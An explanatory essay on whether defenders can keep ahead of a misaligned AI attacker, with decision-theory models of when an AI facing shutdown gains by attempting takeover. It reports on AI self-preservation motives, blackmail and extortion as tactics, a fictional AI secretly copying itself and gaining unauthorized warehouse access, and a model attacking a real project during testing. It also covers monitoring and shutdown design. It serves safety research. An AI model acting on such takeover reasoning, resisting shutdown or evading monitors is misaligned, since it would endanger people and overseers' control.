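Buterin claimed that the second-strongest AI could protect buildings as fast as the strongest builds factories, which assumes that the second isn't too far behind. Kokotajlo feared that even a six-month lead would be too much, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or find a way to sabotage its defenses. Davidson thought six months was fine, because physical construction takes years.

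A lead matters more when things are improving faster. By METR's measure, the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a six-month lead means models can complete tasks about three times as long. If factory output doubles every two years, a six-month lead means only about 19 percent more output. If output doubled every month, the same lead would mean 64 times as much. Davidson's view therefore fits a world where industry grows at roughly familiar speeds, while Kokotajlo's fits one where AI has made it grow almost as fast as software improves.

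Slow construction delays defenders as well as attackers, so it doesn't automatically help defenders. If both sides need three years and the attacker starts six months earlier, it finishes six months earlier. Defenders benefit if their work is quicker, and fitting lamps in existing buildings is probably quicker than building an army. They also benefit if they can see the attacker's factories being built and stop them. Neither advantage helps against an attack that needs little construction, such as a pathogen or a break-in.

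Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone could start building the defensive tools in time. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds them. In *AI 2027*, nobody has the technical ability to make some of these tools until 2028, and by then the misaligned AI might already be undermining anyone who tries.

If AI is no better than humans at strategy, an attacker six months ahead in technical skill would not also be ahead in planning, which removes part of what Kokotajlo fears. Its equipment could still surprise people. Russia made many of Ukraine's cheap interceptors too slow by putting a jet engine on a drone, which didn't take brilliant strategy. Sabotage and withholding a useful defense are also largely technical work. The lead would matter most in software, where a better model can be useful within hours. In physical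 production, it would matter only to the extent that the attacker had used it to build things.

### Whether anyone builds defenses early

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people often don't build a defense even when they could. This doubt applies however large the lead is. His example was people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. If defensive AI should always stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where was the AI that could talk these people out of their delusions, and why had nobody built it beforehand?

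Buterin's own examples partly support Yudkowsky. In 2023, Buterin wrote that one version of civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes, as happened with air pollution and the ozone layer. He stressed that such fixes take deliberate effort. But these fixes began after the damage did, and people couldn't build the next version after a permanent takeover.

Ukraine's record is better than Yudkowsky's question suggests. Intelligence in early 2024 indicated that Russia would launch far more drones the following year, and several organizations began designing cheap interceptors before that happened. The Octopus was ready on time but missed the severe attacks of summer 2025 because of the legal delay. Unlike most defenders, though, the people involved had the advantage of already seeing Shaheds hit their cities.

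Funding has followed the same pattern. On October 30, 2026, Ukraine announced grants to develop air-to-air missiles and radars for use against jet-powered drones. It planned another competition for small jet engines, with up to 350 million hryvnias (less than $10 million) for each project.

Funding for defenses against threats that haven't arrived yet has come largely from a few donors and companies. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for research on ultraviolet light, air filters, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. It requires its projects to be open source so that others can copy them. 80,000 Hours reported that Buterin's first essay inspired Entrepreneur First, which helps people found startups, to launch a program for businesses that make defensive technology.

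Project Glasswing is the clearest case of defenders getting strong AI early. It also partly answers Yudkowsky, because Anthropic chose to let defenders use a dangerous ability first. A company with a six-month lead could do the same with later models. A plateau in AI's strategic ability makes this more useful, because the defenders' own planners could judge what to protect first. Defenders could repair a great deal of software in six months, but on CSIS's schedule for the cruise missile, they would only just have signed the contract by then.

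## Who acts first and who accepts risk

The last of the five premises is that timing and willingness to take risks don't decide the outcome. A plateau in AI's strategic ability gives this premise little support, because an AI doesn't need to be a brilliant strategist to strike first or to take a risk that no government would. A six-month lead helps defenders only if they use it before the attack, and the attacker may be able to choose the date.

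### Four advantages that don't depend on skill

Even if the attacker is no better at planning or engineering, it may be able to choose when to attack, decide faster, accept failure, and use methods that defenders are not allowed to use.

First-move advantage is what a side gains by choosing when and where a conflict begins. Suppose a hospital's security staff stop 95 percent of intrusions on an ordinary weekday but only 60 percent on a holiday weekend. An attacker that waits for the holiday raises its chance of getting in from 5 to 40 percent. The advantage is greatest if the first attack also leaves the other side unable to respond. Japan chose when to attack Pearl Harbor and sank or damaged eight American battleships, but six of them returned to service and Japan lost the war.

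Speed matters most once an attack has begun, when defenders may lose hours waiting for someone to approve a response. It matters less in the years before, when both sides are waiting for factories and laboratories.

How much risk each side accepts depends on what it has to lose. A government may lose its country if a gamble fails, but an AI that expects its developer to delete it next month has only that month to lose. An attacker can also steal, bribe and blackmail, while defenders have to obey the law and answer to voters.

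An attacker will rarely have all four advantages in full. One that can accept failure because its developer is about to replace it can't wait years for the best moment, while one that can wait has more to lose if it fails.

### Why people may hold back their own AI

Even if defenders own AI that could stop the attacker, they might not use it. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AI systems could fail to protect people from a dangerous one, partly because people wouldn't trust them and responsible owners would be reluctant to use them aggressively.

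This argument applies here because it doesn't depend on the attacker being a superior strategist. The distrust is also reasonable. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British government test, a careful official would hesitate to let a similar model hunt for an enemy across other people's networks. A government that is 90 percent sure its tool won't misuse those powers still faces a one in ten chance that it will. If the tool is aligned, the government's caution helps only the attacker, but the government can't know whether the tool is aligned.

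Law restricts defenders even when they trust their tools. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) compares defensive AI to five kinds of organization that already protect people.

| Role of the defensive AI | What it could do | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options outside those systems |
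| Police | Act against lawbreakers | Needs a crime, on its own state's territory |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Other countries may treat this as an act of war |
| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Close adviser to a head of government, or the state itself | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

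Suppose an AI attacker has hidden copies of itself on hijacked computers in three countries. A security company can remove the copies from its clients' machines but not from anyone else's. The police can act on other machines in their own country, but they need foreign governments to help with the rest. Meanwhile, the attacker can move to a fourth country without needing permission.

Acting lawfully also helps defenders. They can raise money openly, hire staff, speak to the public with some credibility and work with the authorities. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, though otto.barten and Martin warn that looser rules might endanger people and would be hard to pass.

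They also raise the possibility that an AI could take over without breaking any law, so the police would have no grounds to stop it. That seems much harder for an attacker with ordinary strategic skill, since it would have to beat everyone else at business and politics while following the same rules.

These limits matter most when defenders have to find the attacker's computers and switch them off, which Buterin calls hunting down the wolves. They matter much less for protecting possible targets, or armoring the sheep, since a hospital needs nobody's permission to patch its own software or install air filters.

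### When a gamble is worth taking

A simple calculation shows why two equally rational sides might make opposite choices. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and the status quo is worth *s*, somewhere in between. An attack that succeeds with probability *q* then has an expected value of *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*, so attacking is the better choice when *q* is greater than *s*.

An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might have an *s* of 0.02. A secure government, which already has most of what it wants, might have an *s* of 0.6. If each has a 5 percent chance of winning, the AI does better by attacking (0.05 against 0.02), but the government does far worse (0.05 against 0.6). For an attack to make sense, the government would need a chance of winning 30 times as high as the AI's minimum.

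*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) offers a way to estimate *s*. In its model, an AI receives a reward *r* at each step, and people shut it down with probability *p* per step unless it takes over. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ*. An AI that never resists can expect a total of *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)), while a takeover is worth *γr*/(1 − *γ*) minus whatever the AI loses in carrying it out. If *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, obedience is worth about 50*r* and takeover is worth 99*r* before that loss, so the AI gains by taking over if the loss is below about 49*r*.

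Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which is wrong for an attacker no better than people at strategy. The model is easy to adapt if we assume that a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and that trying has no other downside. The lowest chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile is then *s*, the value of obedience divided by the value of takeover.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Lowest chance of success worth gambling on |
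|---|---|
| 0.7% | 60% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

The same AI, with the same goals, could therefore act cautiously or recklessly. The top and bottom rows differ only in how soon it expects people to switch it off.

An AI deciding whether to attack would consider more than the chance of shutdown. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) lists five factors: how much the AI values its best peaceful option, how much it values what a takeover would bring, how much it dislikes the means it would have to use, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. If a war would destroy half of what the AI wanted to control, victory is worth 0.5, and the AI in the example needs a 4 percent chance of success instead of 2 percent.

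Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments about superintelligence can mostly ignore an AI's other options and its attitude to failure, because they assume that takeover would be easy and almost certain to succeed. In one of them, an AI that wants a single paperclip takes over the world to make sure it has one. That plan would look much less attractive if it had even a 1 percent chance of getting the paperclip destroyed. An attacker of ordinary strategic skill faces far worse odds than that, so its other options and its attitude to failure could decide whether it attacks.

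### Attacking early or waiting

An AI that hides its goals can wait until it is stronger, but waiting is risky. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how further training might change the AI's goal, or its developer might abandon the model for a better one. The AI has to weigh these risks against how much waiting would improve its chances of success.

Suppose an attack today would have a 10 percent chance of success, and each month of preparation adds two percentage points. If the AI also has a 10 percent chance each month of losing its opportunity, it does best to attack after four or five months, when its chance of success is no more than 20 percent. If the monthly risk is only 1 percent, it does best to wait almost four years, until success is certain. Replacing models quickly could therefore lead an AI to attack earlier, when it is more likely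 to fail.

otto.barten and Martin give three reasons why a weak AI might attempt a "blitz" against existing systems instead of building up power slowly. It may expect shutdown and prefer a long shot to certain defeat. It may want something smaller than control of the world and not consider the wider consequences. Or it may be overconfident or simply mistaken about its situation.

Human-level strategy makes that last reason much more likely. To judge whether an attack will work, an AI has to predict how governments, companies and other AIs will respond, and even the best human planners often get such predictions wrong. It also has to hide its preparations from people who understand strategy as well as it does. It therefore can't be sure of winning, though a superintelligence might be.

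When many AIs are each guessing whether they are strong enough to win, the most optimistic one acts first. If 100 independent AI systems all want to take over, and each has a 5 percent chance of badly overestimating its strength, the chance that at least one attacks too early is over 99 percent. But the systems may not be independent. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake and attack together, or all judge correctly and wait.

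Commenters on the post disagreed about how rational such an AI would be. One thought that any system with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would behave quite rationally. Another replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own future, because training might never have tested it on that.

A third objection was that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably try other options before launching an attack it expected to lose. It could trade, ask for legal rights, or argue publicly for its goals, and its writings might keep influencing people after its deletion. A competent human in its position would consider these options. But bargaining requires the AI to admit that it has goals of its own, and it may expect its developer to respond by retraining it.

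### How current models treat risk

The calculations so far assume that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average result. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how close current models come to this. In one test, a model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount that varied from 5 to 15. A risk-neutral model switches to the guaranteed amount when it reaches about 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, so it gave up some expected tokens for certainty, while GPT-5.6 was as close to risk-neutral as the test could measure.

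Most of the newest models showed this pattern, apparently because they calculate the average of each option and choose the larger one. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. In one scenario, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble that would allow 80 or 10 with equal probability. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14. Its stated reason was that human oversight catches its mistakes, so its choice may reflect its view of oversight more than a dislike of risk.

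Mikaelson and colleagues used hypothetical bets, nearly all at even odds, and they caution that the models' answers may not predict how they act as agents. An AI considering an attack would face a small chance of an enormous gain, which these bets don't test. Several leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, though even at $10 million GPT-5.6 Sol gave up only about 8 percent of the average payoff.

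Developers might be able to train the willingness to gamble out of their models. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI so that each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. A risk-neutral AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only in return for more than half of it, while the AI they propose would cooperate for very little.

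Their example uses the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes, so a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of $394 is worth slightly more than the rebellion. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

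The method fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of getting paid. That makes it better suited to an attacker with ordinary strategic skill than to a superintelligence, because the ordinary attacker has good reason to doubt that it would win.

Training may not produce exactly this attitude, or may produce it only in familiar situations. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes training four models to adopt a written description of a risk-averse character. The models did about as well on a test of risk aversion as models trained directly on that kind of question, and two of the four did better than the directly trained versions on unfamiliar questions. These results are encouraging, but none of the models was trying to take over anything. An AI that was already hiding its goals might fake caution in training, and someone could train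 the caution out of a stolen model.

### What failed attacks teach

Defenders who survive an attack can learn from it, and how much they learn may matter more than the odds of any single attempt. Suppose an attacker, or a series of attackers, makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If defenders instead learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chances fall from 5 percent to 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The probability that any attempt succeeds then stays just under 10 percent, even if the attempts continue forever.

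Other assumptions give very different results.

| What happens after failed attempts | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | Just under 10% |
| Defenders start learning only after the fifth failure | 26% |
| Defenders learn from only every fourth failure | 33% |
| Nobody learns anything | 64% |
| The attacker learns, gaining one percentage point each time | 96% |

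Defenders come closest to the top row when an attempt is easy to notice and one fix works everywhere, as with a flaw in widely used software. They are closer to the middle when they mistake attempts for accidents or when institutions respond slowly, as the US government did with DNA screening. The bottom row fits an attacker that can see why it failed and try again from a computer nobody has found.

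Failures at one company may also teach others little, since unauthorized attacks became rarer in Anthropic's newer models but more common in OpenAI's.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, Thornley and a critic argued about the value of failed attacks. The critic suggested that it might be better for early AIs to be willing to gamble, because a takeover attempt that was very unlikely to succeed would be powerful evidence of danger. People would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated evidence from a laboratory, the critic argued, whereas risk-averse AIs might do nothing until a more capable system took over.

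Thornley replied that the evidence would probably be too weak to prompt international coordination. People could say that AIs sometimes do strange things, that one company had made a mistake, or that a shutdown would cost too much. The AI could claim it had acted in humanity's interest, and the news might never leave the company. An attempt that got far enough to convince everyone would also have a better chance of succeeding. Thornley thought an AI might need more than a 1 percent chance of success before it tried, which is a large risk to accept for the sake of a warning.

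Both points seem right, so the most useful warnings are probably small ones that outsiders can examine. If a company reports an attempt to copy a model to an outside server, for example, defenders can learn a good deal without a country being put at risk.

A sudden jump in AI's abilities could also leave no time for small warnings. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that people met weaker versions of cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. Even an AI no better than humans at strategy could make a sudden jump in biology, and its first serious attack could then kill millions of people. Defenders can learn from such a catastrophe only if enough of them survive with working institutions.

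### Threats and deterrence

An attacker may hope to win without carrying out its attack. otto.barten and Martin expect an early attacker to use blackmail and extortion to get resources or to create enough confusion to survive.

The attacker can make some threats that people can't credibly make in return. It doesn't breathe or eat, so it could threaten to start a nuclear war or make farmland useless, while people who did the same would be destroying what they need to live. But an AI that still needs people for electricity, chips and repairs would be harmed too. If carrying out the threat would also shut the AI down, defenders have some reason to doubt the threat and refuse to give in.

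That reasoning is weaker if the AI expects deletion anyway. With an *s* of 0.02, it loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat, but it also gains nothing unless people give in first. Threats to release stolen files or cut off a city's electricity are more believable, because the attacker could carry them out and keep running. But they reveal that an attacker exists, so defenders can start looking for it.

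Defenders can deter an attack by making it likely to fail or by making failure worse for the attacker. The second method works poorly on an AI that expects to be replaced, because the obvious punishment is shutdown, which it already expects. Defenders could instead give it more to lose. Suppose a developer promises to preserve its old models and give them some resources, and keeping the promise would raise *s* from 0.02 to 0.3. If the AI thinks the developer has an even chance of keeping it, *s* rises to 0.16. The AI would then refuse any attack with less than a 16 percent chance of success, whereas before it would have accepted a 3 percent chance.

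Threatening to shut AI down indiscriminately could make it more likely to confront people. Saklakov proves that if an AI loses nothing by confronting people, and both sides understand this, peace isn't stable, because people have a reason to shut the AI down before it acts, and the AI can anticipate that. In the adapted model, raising the chance of shutdown from 1 to 10 percent per step lowers the chance of success the AI needs to justify a confrontation from 51 to 9 percent. A rule that ties shutdown to specific misconduct avoids much of this problem, because an AI that behaves well is less likely to be shut down.

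Deterrence will also weaken as people let machines run more of the economy. An attacker that depends on thousands of electricians has to keep them alive and willing to work. If robots maintained the grid and the chip factories, the attacker could survive without people, and its most extreme threats would be more credible.

### Moves the defenders can make first

Defenders can act before an attack, even though they can't choose when it comes. Hardening, which means fixing weaknesses in advance, lowers the attacker's chance of success and can prevent an attack altogether if it brings that chance below *s*. For an AI with an *s* of 0.02, defenders would have to stop more than 98 percent of attempts. If promises had raised its *s* to 0.16, stopping 85 percent would be enough. Hardening and fair treatment therefore work better together than alone.

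otto.barten and Martin recommend several imperfect layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. They add that this fails if the attacker can win in a single field and victory there is enough for a takeover. Strong network security doesn't make up for having no protection against an engineered pathogen, so defenders should start with whichever field could defeat them on its own.

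Monitoring takes away some of the attacker's control over when to act, because defenders may find its preparations before it is ready. otto.barten and Martin imagine a logistics AI that passes its safety tests, then secretly copies its core processes to ancillary systems and exploits minor flaws to get limited access to the control systems of partner companies' warehouses. Each step looks like routine maintenance. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power. People compare the two reports and isolate the AI's servers. This fictional example shows why defenders need monitors that don't rely on the AI's own records.

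Shutting down the system is the defenders' most direct move, and they need to prepare for it. Someone needs the authority to order a shutdown at night, operators need a physical switch that software can't override, and hospitals need a way to work without the system. Otherwise, the people in charge may hesitate until the attacker has copied itself elsewhere.

False alarms make that hesitation worse. Suppose 10 of 10,000 AI systems are preparing an attack, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises about 109 alarms, and only about 8 percent are real. Officials who had to delete a valuable system after every alarm would soon ignore the monitor. If they can instead pause a system, keep a copy and restore it after an investigation, a false alarm wastes a few hours of work, and being flagged is less of a threat to a harmless AI.
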